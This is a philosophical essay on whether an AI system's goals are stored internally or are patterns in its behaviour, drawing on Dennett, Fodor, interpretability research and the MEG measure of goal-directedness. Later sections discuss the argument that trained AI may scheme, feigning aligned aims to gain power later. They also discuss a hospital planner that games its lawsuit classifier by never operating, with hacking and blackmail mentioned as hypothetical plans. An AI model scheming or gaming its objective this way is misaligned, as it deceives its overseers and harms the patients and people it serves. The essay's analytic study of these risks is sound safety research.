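# Whether an AI system's goals are located inside it or belong to its behaviour as a whole

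## What it means to say that a goal is not stored anywhere

People explain the behaviour of animals, other people and computer programs by citing their goals. Philosophers of mind and AI researchers disagree about what such an explanation refers to. Some hold that a goal is an internal state that the system acts on. Others hold that a goal is a pattern in what the system would do across many situations, and belongs to its behaviour as a whole. The dispute is older than today's AI systems, and one of its standard examples is a chess program.

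In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) reports that the designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because anyone playing against the rival could count on chasing its queen around the board. The rival program contained many levels of explicit representation, but nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

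Dennett doesn't describe the program's insides, but suppose it looks a few moves ahead and gives higher scores to positions where its pieces can reach more squares. A queen in the open reaches more squares than any other piece, so moves that bring the queen out tend to score well. The program then plays such moves in game after game, although its programmer wrote a rule about mobility and none about queens.

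(Strictly, the designer attributed a belief about what to do, and not a want. Little hangs on this here. "It wants its queen out early" would predict much the same moves, and the code contains no such want either.)

Some systems do have a goal that an observer can point to. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated with "language agents", characters whose actions a language model plans. Each agent has a file of plain English sentences recording its observations, plans and aims. One agent's initial description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software passed that aim to the language model with a summary of recent events, and the agent went round the town inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like. The goal is a sentence in a file, and the file helps to cause the agent's behaviour.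 A goal that is not stored anywhere is like the chess program's queen habit and unlike the aim of planning the party.

### Three views of what a goal is

Representationalism is the view that having a goal requires an internal state that represents it and helps cause action. A representation here is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as information about that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version. Dennett told the chess story in a review of a book by Fodor. On Fodor's version, a thinker desires that *p* if and only if some mental representation *S* means that *p* and the thinker stands in the right psychological relation to *S*. Philosophers describe this relation by saying that *S* is in the thinker's "desire-box". The box stands for a functional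 role, which is the way *S* interacts with beliefs and other states to produce action, and it need not be a place in the brain.

Fodor's theory that beliefs and desires involve stored sentences covers only states that play a causal role as episodes in a mental process. It does not require a stored sentence for a belief such as Dennett's example that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, which most people hold though hardly anyone has ever had the thought. The same restriction offers an answer to the chess story. The program represents the position on the board, and perhaps some rules for moving the pieces, but it never consults a rule about getting the queen out, so the theory gives no reason to expect such a rule inside it. A person can likewise reason validly without consulting the laws of logic. A representationalist would therefore say that the program has the goal of getting its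 queen out only tacitly, if at all.

That answer protects the theory, but it concedes that attributing a goal to the program can be true enough to help an opponent win games even if nothing inside the program corresponds to that goal. A tacit goal involving the queen matters as much to the opponent as an explicit one.

Dispositionalism is the view that having a goal consists in being disposed to act in certain ways. A disposition is a fact about what a system would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their main statement of the view from Robert Stalnaker, who defined desire and belief as a pair:

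- A system desires that *P* when it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *P* about if its beliefs, whatever they are, were true.
- A system believes that *P* when it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires, whatever they are, if *P* and its other beliefs were true.

Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, so an observer has to attribute them together. On this view, the chess program probably wants to get its queen out. The test is whether its moves would tend to bring the queen out in a wide range of positions, including positions that no game has reached. A program would fail this test if its queen came out in three games only because its opponents left it no other legal move.

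The facts that matter to this kind of dispositionalist make up what AI researchers call a system's policy, the mapping from every situation it could face to the probabilities of its actions there. For the chess program, the policy would be an enormous table giving the chance of each move in each legal position. Nobody could write the table out, but the code determines all of it. Dennett made nearly the same point when he described a computer program as a very complicated specification of a "multi-track disposition", meaning dispositions to acquire further dispositions and eventually to produce some output.

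Some dispositionalists look beyond outward behaviour. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel argues that the relevant pattern also includes cognitive dispositions, such as a readiness to draw certain conclusions, and dispositions to have conscious experiences. He objects that representationalism assumes too much about how a mind is built, "reifying a cartoon sketch of the mind".

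Interpretationism is the view that a system has whatever goals the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Dennett's version rests on the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. List (2025) quotes this definition in *Can AI systems have free will?* but worries that it seems to make agency depend on the observer. Dennett did add that attributing beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, which rules out thermometers. The chess program plausibly meets this condition, because an opponent at the board has no time to work through the scoring rule but can make a prediction at once by assuming that the program wants its queen out.

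The two views that look to behaviour differ mainly in emphasis. A dispositionalist takes the goal to be the disposition itself, whether or not anyone interprets it, while an interpretationist gives the final word to the best interpretation. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, neither requires any particular internal structure. (Goal reductionism, the position that goal-talk only classifies behaviour, is a relative of both.)

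### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that an AI system's goals are not stored anywhere might mean any of the following:

- **What having a goal consists in.** To have the goal just is to have a certain pattern of behaviour or dispositions.
- **Its physical basis.** The machinery that produces the pattern is spread across the system, with no single part responsible.
- **Where the evidence is.** Researchers who want to know a system's goals should study what it does and not look inside.

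People confuse these claims, typically by concluding that if a goal is a pattern in behaviour, there is nothing inside the system to find. The chess program shows why that doesn't follow.

If dispositionalism is correct, the queen goal consists entirely in a pattern of moves. In the version imagined above, the physical basis of that pattern is tiny. One number in the code sets how much mobility counts, and if the programmer changes it to zero, the queen stays at home. A second programmer could produce the same moves without any such number. Her program might give points for attacking pawns and for threats near the enemy king, and search too shallowly to notice that the opponent can harass the queen. Removing any one of these features would weaken the habit without eliminating it. A dispositionalist must say that both programs have the same queen goal. Dispositionalism therefore does not determine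 whether the goal's basis is compact or spread out, and somebody has to examine the particular system to find out.

Dennett described a case with the same structure. Programmers build a robot, Ruth, whose internal processes copy those of a woman named Mary as closely as anyone likes. They give another robot, Sally, an equivalent program that computes its results differently. Dennett held that if Mary believes something, so do Ruth and Sally, because the same attributions predict the actions of all three. He allowed that Sally's delays and errors might not match Mary's, but said that belief attribution was never meant to predict those. A representationalist would want to inspect Sally before agreeing. Even if both sides agree completely about how Sally works internally, they can still disagree about what she believes.

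What a goal consists in is a separate question from what counts as evidence for it. A reader who knows some chess and finds the mobility number in the first program's code can predict, before the program has played a game, that it will bring its queen out. She has learned about the pattern by looking inside, even though we are assuming that the goal is only that pattern. In one way the code is better evidence than a record of past games, because it determines what the program would do in every position, while the games cover only the positions that arose. Conversely, a representationalist without access to the code can use the program's behaviour as evidence about what it represents, much as people do with each other.

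Dennett accused Fodor of having "confused a conceptual answer with a causal answer", that is, of treating a question about what representing something amounts to as a question about the mechanism. Dennett accepted that inner representations might turn out to be necessary for cognition, and that not just any structure could support a mind: "If our brains were as homogeneous as jelly we could not think." But he denied that we can infer directly from what we attribute to a system that it contains a matching item. If hamsters turned out to make decisions like good Bayesians (reasoners who weigh evidence by the rules of probability), he saw no reason to expect formulas of probability theory inside the hamster.

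Representationalism does not imply that a goal occupies one small part of a system. The "desire-box" is a name for a role, which a pattern of activity across millions of components could play. Shard theory is the hypothesis that trained networks contain many learned computations, which different contexts activate. This is a claim about how motivation is built, and it does not by itself define what having a goal is.

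### Systems that nobody wrote line by line

The chess program's designer could read its code. Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, and their developers write the procedure that trains the network, not the rules it ends up following. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes how a language model works. The model converts each word or word fragment of a text into a long list of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic update these lists, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier words, and the model uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic, until the predictions fit a large body of text. Developers then usually train the model further to produce responses that people or other AI systems rate highly. The result is a policy, since it gives the probabilities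 of what comes next for any text, but the weights have no comments explaining what they are for.

Researchers who look inside such networks use a small vocabulary.

A neuron is a simple unit in the network that uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives into a single output number.

An activation is the number a neuron produces for a particular input, or the list of numbers a whole layer produces. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

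A feature is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where movement in one direction might correspond to the text being in French, for example. Such a direction usually involves many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many features.

A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out a computation. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the work of Nanda and colleagues, who found that a network had learned a method for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The parts of the network that carry out this method form a circuit.

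A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. In the case that Goldstein and Levinstein examine most closely, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then used probes to predict from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the predictions were wrong 1.7% of the time.

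The Othello result is impressive, but a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations. For that information to count as a representation, the system must use it. To show that it does, researchers have to intervene on the activations and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The state of a board is also closer to a belief than to a goal.

The question matters in practice because developers want to know what a trained system would pursue in situations that nobody has tested. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, much of the worry about AI safety is that systems might systematically pursue goals that conflict with humanity's, which assumes that the systems have goals at all. Developers can examine a system's behaviour, its internals or both. Behavioural tests cover a finite number of situations, and language models can act quite differently after a small change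 in the wording of a request, so a model's good conduct on one set of prompts may be a weak guide to its behaviour on others. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question of what language models believe and want to be easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers have perfect internal access to these systems. That seems too hopeful, since the access is to billions of numbers and researchers still have to work out what they do.

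The result of searching inside a trained system also depends on what the developer is looking for. If the system's goal resembles the sentence about the Valentine's Day party, the developer could learn a great deal by finding and reading it. If the goal resembles the queen habit, even the best tools will not find an item that means "get the queen out", and that failure would be no evidence that the system lacks the habit. A search for whatever causes the queen to come out could still succeed, if whoever found the mobility number recognised that it would have this effect.

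## Arguments that goals are patterns in behaviour, and the objections

Dennett argued for treating goals as patterns in behaviour in two papers. *True Believers* (1981) examines why predicting people by their beliefs and desires works, and *Real Patterns* (1991) examines what makes any pattern real. Most of his examples concern belief, but he attributes belief and desire together, and the argument is much the same for both.

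### Dennett's argument

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out what it will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes that it will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, she asks what a rational agent in its position would believe and want. By default, she assumes that it believes the relevant truths its experience has made available, and that it has basic desires, such as for survival, food and the absence of pain, and also wants whatever it believes will help satisfy them. This seldom yields a single prediction, but Dennett estimates that in chess it usually rules out about ninety percent of the legal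 moves.

An observer could describe almost anything this way. Dennett imagines someone explaining that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put. But everybody knew that it would, and the speaker chose the belief and the desire to fit, so the attribution adds no predictive power. (Whether this disposes of the general worry that any behaviour fits some goal is another matter.)

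The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder problem. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything people do by tracking particles. They don't need the intentional stance, so perhaps people have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers who can't do the physics.

Dennett replied that such Martians would miss a fact, however well they predicted the particles. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They could predict the exact movements of his fingers on the phone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But they would miss that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In another of his stories, a Martian and a human watch a Mrs Gardner answer the phone. The caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks him to pick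 up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision.

The human could ignore the intersection because her prediction would still have been correct if the journey had changed in many ways. If the nearest shop had been shut, the driver would probably have found another one. Attributing a goal captures this kind of fact, in which the outcome stays the same while the route to it varies. Dennett concludes that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

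Successful prediction requires some pattern in the world to exploit, so Dennett needed an account of when a pattern is really there. He printed six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots, using a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones and then adds random errors. Sending someone the full list of dots takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If the rectangle contains only a few errors, a shorter message can describe five black bars and list the exceptions. Dennett says a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone can come up with it. In his noisiest rectangle, the errors have obliterated the bars, and describing it as bars with exceptions saves nothing.

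Arithmetic shows why he adds "whether or not anyone can come up with it". Pointing to one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine wrong dots add about 90 bits to the message. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list of exceptions takes more than 2,000 bits, while sending every dot takes only 900. The bars are still a real pattern, because a more efficient code can record the same errors in about 730 bits.

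An agent's policy, written out situation by situation, corresponds to the full list. A goal attribution is a much shorter description that gets most of the entries right and treats the rest as noise. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's reading of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour, and so undermines the usual justification for calling the patterns real. Even if that is right, the Martians' mistake about the stockbroker doesn't depend on how many bits a description takes.

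Two descriptions of the same data can both pass Dennett's test. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that errs less often but takes more work. Both can get rich by betting on what comes next. Dennett then has them interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she will do, but Brown's interpretation implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can dismiss the failure as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett holds that both interpretations might do equally well over the long run, and that no deeper fact would then settle which one gives her real beliefs and desires. This is hard to accept, because betting records measure how often an interpretation is right, and someone who cares about Ella (or about a rare disaster caused by an AI system)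 cares more about being right in the one case that matters.

### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's largest example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of square cells that are each on or off. The entire physics of this world is one rule, which sets each cell's state at the next tick according to how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

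Some configurations behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape every four ticks, slightly further along a diagonal. An eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. No cell ever moves, but an observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict what will happen without computing every cell, though stray debris may spoil the prediction.

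One can, in principle, build a universal computer from such parts, meaning a machine able to run any program. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. If this machine ran a chess program, an observer could predict its future in several ways. She could apply the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. She could treat it as a computer and follow its symbols. Or she could assume it is trying to achieve checkmate and work out White's best move, which a good player can do in her head.

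Every cell in Dennett's Game of Life example is visible, so the chess-playing machine's goal of checkmate is not an extra ingredient that an observer of the cells has missed. But the example supports Dennett less than it might seem to, because the machine is running a chess program, and streams of gliders presumably encode the position on the board and what counts as winning. Fodor could accept all of this, since the example shows that a goal attribution can be true of a vast array of dots but leaves open whether the goal needs an internal counterpart.

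The bars are more useful for that question, because Dennett found a second way to print them. He began with dots clustered loosely around five centres, so the bars had blurry edges. A simple procedure then picked narrow strips three dots high at random and made the dots in each strip match the majority. Sharp edges gradually emerged, although the procedure contains no instruction to draw them. A careful observer can tell the two kinds of rectangle apart, because the original program nearly always puts the edges at exact multiples of ten dots. She may still reasonably describe both as "five bars".

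Fodor expected the neat beliefs and desires of everyday psychology to come from equally neat structures in the brain, with noise added. Dennett thought the neatness might arise late, as it does in the second printing process, perhaps because people have to put complicated states into separate words. He still expected some loose version of Fodor's language-of-thought hypothesis to prove correct, but as a separate discovery about the brain.

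### Goal realism and goal reductionism

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), the AI researchers Belrose and Pope used similar ideas to dispute an argument that future AI systems may "scheme", meaning pretend to share their developers' aims in order to gain power later. The argument, set out in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, is that a very wide range of goals would give a schemer reason to behave well during training, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to behave equally well. In that sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

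Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would rule out machine learning. They cite an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 addition problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems get most other sums wrong, yet trained networks generalise to sums they have not seen. Counting possible behaviours is therefore a poor guide to what training produces. A defender of Carlsmith's argument might say that counting goals is different, because goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and reject it in favour of goal reductionism, which holds that talk of goals is only a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI system learns many rules of thumb that different contexts activate, and people may or may not decide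 to sum these up as a goal.

Dennett is less dismissive of goals than the label "reductionist" suggests. He thinks the observer chooses only whether to use the intentional stance, and that the pattern in behaviour exists before she makes that choice.

Carlsmith notes that some writers on scheming talk as though a model had a "goal slot" separate from its "goal-achieving engine", so that changing what is in the slot would smoothly redirect the engine. As part of their case against realism, Belrose and Pope quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that this flexibility is inefficient because the system has to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it is given another. For example, a delivery robot that always returns to the same depot can rely on a few learned routes. A robot with a separate slot for its destination needs a map of the whole city, and if it is never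 sent anywhere else, storing that map gives it no advantage in training.

That argument is strong for systems that do one job but weaker for a language model, which has to carry out whatever task the prompt describes and so can use most of the map. Belrose and Pope also observe that training a whole network together generally works better than combining separately trained modules. But a network trained as a whole might still develop a separable part, and only examining actual networks can show whether it has.

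### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope go further and argue that even if a system had an explicit inner objective, that objective need not be its goal. They imagine a hospital system for planning operations. A language model proposes *N* plans. A classifier, a network trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its choice depends on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the classifier, even though it would be natural to say that the system's goal is to minimise lawsuits. Belrose and Pope compare the classifier to a piece of evidence that updates the language model's prior expectations.

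They expect that a very large *N* would turn up plans that exploit the classifier's blind spots, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They do not expect it to turn up plans to hack the server or blackmail the administrators, because such plans are no more likely than others to have the simple features that distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the classifier's training data.

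Some invented numbers show how far this supports their claim that inner goals "would be irrelevant". Suppose that the never-operate plan gets the best score of all, and that the language model proposes it with probability 0.001 on each draw. The system will choose it whenever it appears, so the chance that the system chooses it is

1 − 0.999<sup>*N*</sup>

which is about 1% for 10 plans, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. The language model and the classifier are the same throughout. A patient whose hospital considers ten plans can expect an operation, and a patient whose hospital considers a thousand probably shouldn't.

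The comparison with evidence holds, but strong evidence can overwhelm a prior. Picking the best of *N* proposals multiplies a plan's probability by roughly *N* × *F*<sup>*N*−1</sup>, where *F* is the fraction of proposals that score worse. With ten proposals, a middling plan (*F* = 0.5) becomes about fifty times rarer, while a plan near the top becomes almost ten times more common. With a thousand proposals, the middling plan is almost never picked. The inner objective therefore matters more as the search grows, so calling it "irrelevant" is too strong.

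The argument still supports a weaker claim, that the label on an objective can be a bad guide to what the system will do. A hospital that refuses to operate on anybody is not avoiding lawsuits in the usual sense. The language model also limits what can happen. If it proposes hacking the server once in a trillion draws, a search over a thousand plans has about a one-in-a-billion chance of considering the idea. Belrose and Pope concede in a note that a real system would probably not search by drawing complete plans at random, but they think a different method would pull behaviour still further from the inner objective. It might, but a cleverer search could also find high-scoring plans that random draws almost never reach, which would make the objective matter more.

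### What a frog aims at

Fodor pointed out that natural selection can't easily determine exactly what a frog wants. In a pond where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same number of flies. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the frog's success doesn't settle whether it is snapping at flies, black dots, or things that are either one. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which it was. Since selection couldn't account for that fact, he ended up attacking the theory of natural selection.

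Belrose and Pope regard this as a warning about where goal realism leads. They follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who held that Fodor was wrong to assume a perfectly determinate inner goal. If frogs have no such goals, natural selection never had to favour one over another. Belrose and Pope argue that training an AI system likewise means getting it to behave well in the scenarios it is likely to meet, and that a system that does so aims at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

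This argument conflates what a system would do with what its past environment selected for. If one frog snaps at a small lead pellet and another doesn't, the two have different policies, and a reductionist can say that they have different goals. Yet their ancestors' pond contained no pellets, so it favoured neither frog. Belrose and Pope say in a note that a goal cannot change without a change in behaviour in some possible scenario, which ties goals to everything a system would do, including in situations that never came up. Elsewhere in the essay they promise to reduce questions about goals to questions about "behaviors observable in the training data", a much narrower range of behaviour.

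A reductionist can dismiss the question of what a frog really aims at if no possible situation would reveal a difference, but what the frog will do with a pellet remains a real question. Belrose and Pope do list as an open problem which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. A comment on the essay gives a reassuring example. Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end, and it learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Adding a few pellets to the pond might do the same for frogs, but someone would have to anticipate that pellets could be a problem.

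### The lookup-table machine

If goals are patterns in behaviour, two systems with the same policy have the same goals. Ned Block's paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses like a person by looking up each reply in a stored list of conversations. Block was writing about intelligence, but the objection also applies to goals, because it is hard to believe that this machine has the same goals as a person who would give the same replies.

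Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, and storing them in a machine. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for a person until the hour is up. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. Suppose the stored conversations all read like those of somebody trying to borrow money. A purely behavioural view implies that the machine wants a loan, even though it only looks up the next line.

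One reply is that nobody could build the lookup table. If the judge has a thousand sensible things to say at each of twenty turns, the table needs 10<sup>60</sup> entries, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett argues that a small increase in the variety of situations a real system must handle tends to make its design enormously more complicated, and that a finite brain can cope only by using compact, general principles. Rich and flexible behaviour in any system that can exist is therefore good evidence of internal organisation.

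The reply explains why the machine is no guide to real cases, but Block needed it only to be possible, because he was asking what intelligence consists in. A dispositionalist who says that the table wants nothing has made the inner process part of having a goal, and so has moved some way towards representationalism. One who says that the table does want a loan keeps the view intact but accepts a strange result. Accepting that result seems better if we ask about goals in order to know what a system will do, since the judge's savings are equally at risk whether or not the table wants anything.

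DeVita makes a similar objection in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, arguing that interpretivism (another name for interpretationism) ascribes mental states to existing AI systems that don't have them. An interpretationist will ask which predictions fail if we ascribe these states. If none do, the disagreement is about what "belief" or "desire" should apply to.

### Whether a pattern can cause anything

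In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor held that beliefs and desires must have causal powers as well as contents. When we say that someone crossed the road because she wanted a coffee, we seem to be naming a cause. If her desire is only a pattern in what she does, the explanation may be circular, since it uses her behaviour to explain that same behaviour.

Dennett answers this in a note to *Real Patterns*. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a crowd more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York can read it and form the belief that lunch is free. Changing the sign's typeface makes much less difference than changing its meaning. We can vary the sign or the city and observe the effect, which is how scientists ordinarily test for causes. Dennett concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power.

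The explanation is also less circular than it looks. Saying that a sugar lump dissolved in tea because it is soluble does more than redescribe that event, since solubility covers what the lump would do in any water. In the same way, the woman's desire for coffee covers what she would do if the café were shut or if a friend offered her a cup, and her crossing the road is only one instance. Dennett's answer doesn't provide a particular inner event that carries the content "coffee" and sets her legs moving. Fodor thought that a real desire required such an event, and Dennett did not.

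### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Commenting on a draft of the 2024 essay, Carlsmith said he finds a "hazy" argument most compelling, which is that there seem to be lots of ways a model could end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight without some story about why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope respond that there also seem to be lots of ways a network could memorise its training data and fail on everything else, and that networks mostly don't.

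This exchange does not depend on whether AI systems have goal slots. A reductionist can restate Carlsmith's worry as one about policies that behave well throughout training and badly when a later opportunity arises. Machine learning's success at generalising is some evidence against that worry, but reductionism does not add to that evidence.

One commenter on the published essay admired its point about generalisation but called its attempt to do away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism", Dennett's term for theories that try to explain too much too fast by skipping levels. Another argued that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. This commenter reasoned that a specification made up of "the goal is" and whatever random bits come next is shorter than one that names helpfulness, so random goals are easy to specify. The commenter also argued that a capable system with almost any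 random goal would do well in training, because scheming would serve its goal.

This assumes that the system has a slot for a goal, which Belrose and Pope deny. The same commenter argues more convincingly that anyone who asks about very powerful AI has already supposed that it can plan and deceive, so the fact that few networks can is not reassuring. The disagreement then is over whether a system could plan that well without some part that specifies what the plans are for, and Dennett's argument does not resolve this.

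### What ChatGPT wants

Dennett's critics have long suspected that interpretationists don't really believe in beliefs and desires. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, beliefs and desires don't exist, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". That view is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon.

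*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) sets out the general position that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) defends a version of this position. Goldstein and Lederman call their view objective interpretationism and compare psychology with geology. Tectonic plates exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of the geological data. Likewise, a system has beliefs and desires exactly when the best theory of its behaviour includes them, and that theory need not mention structured representations inside the system. Nobody thinks that the Earth merely behaves as if it had plates. On their view, nobody should say that a chatbot merely behaves as if it had desires either, if desires belong in the best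 theory of what it does.

This adds a stricter standard to Dennett's, since the attribution has to explain the behaviour and not just predict it with little effort. Jones's interpretation of Ella may not meet this standard, because it makes money but explains nothing about her death. The comparison with geology has a weakness, however. Geologists infer from earthquakes and mountain ranges that large slabs of rock push against each other, and these slabs cause the data rather than being patterns in it. A realist about goals could use the same comparison to argue that psychologists should look for the internal causes of behaviour.

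Goldstein and Lederman suggest treating each conversation with a language model as roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, rather than looking for one agent across all of them. Goldstein and Levinstein had been tentative about whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as promoting goals at all, and a model that helps one user with a tax return while playing a pirate for another doesn't look like one agent with settled aims. If each conversation has its own agent, the tax adviser and the pirate need not agree about anything. This makes it more plausible to attribute goals within a conversation, but a developer who has learned what the agent in one conversation wants may know very little about the agent in the next, although the same weights produce both.

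## How a goal can be measured from a policy

Dennett's lectern doesn't count as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world, because attributing that desire to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. This suggests that an observer can measure how far a system pursues a particular goal by how much better she predicts its behaviour when she supposes it has that goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

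### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

An observer who predicts from a goal has to allow for mistakes. If she assumed that a system always took the best action, a single slip would refute her. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a system could have, and assume as little else about it as possible. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it satisfies the goal.
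2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts what the system does. The accuracy of a prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the system took, averaged over what the system does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of treating every available action as equally likely.

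The policies in step 2 have to be as random as possible so that the goal gets no credit for anything else the observer might assume, such as a habit of turning left. In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function *U* is

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log π′(*D* | *s*) − log(1/*k*) ) ]

where π′ ranges over the policies from step 2, *s* is what the system can observe when it makes decision *D*, *k* is the number of actions open to it at that point, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what the system does.

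The paper's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves left or right. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

A policy that gets the cheese with probability *q* has an average utility of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. The most random way to achieve this is to go towards the cheese with probability *q* whichever side it is on. The observer therefore has one candidate policy for each value of *q*, and the best predictor of this mouse is the one with *q* = 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its accuracy is

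0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing left or right with equal probability has an accuracy of log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from *q* = 1, so its accuracy is 0 and its score is 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence the behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If a mouse goes to the cheese in 16 trials out of 20, its record is about 47 times more likely under *q* = 0.8 than under coin-flipping, which is roughly *e* raised to the power 20 × 0.19. This ratio slightly overstates the evidence for the goal, because the observer chose *q* after seeing the record. Twenty successes out of 20 would give a ratio of about a million.

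Being predictable is not enough for a policy to score above 0. A mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time. None of the candidate policies favours the left, so the one that best predicts the mouse is the coin flip, and the mouse scores 0.

### Scale, bounds and the mouse that avoids cheese

Utilities have no natural unit, so the score shouldn't depend on whether the cheese is worth 1 or 2. In simple cases like this one, the most random policies choose each action with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>β*u*</sup>, where *u* is the action's expected utility and β measures how strongly the system favours better actions. MEG searches over every value of β, so doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. If an observer instead fixed β at 1, she would predict the perfect mouse with an accuracy of −0.13 when the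 utilities were ±1 and −0.018 when they were ±2, so the mouse would seem keener on cheese only because she had changed the units.

The score also stays the same if the observer multiplies the utilities by a negative number, which turns a taste for cheese into an aversion. Going towards the cheese a fifth of the time is the same policy as avoiding it four fifths of the time, so both goals generate the same candidates. A mouse that never goes near the cheese therefore scores 0.69, as high as one that always finds it. This is reasonable if the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. But a developer who used it to check that a system was pursuing the intended goal would get the same high score from a system that reliably prevented that goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than a random policy.

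The score ranges from 0 to the sum of log *k* over all the system's decisions, where *k* is the number of options at each decision. The maximum is about 0.69 for one two-way choice and 6.9 for ten such choices. Longer tasks give an observer more chances to see evidence of a goal, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

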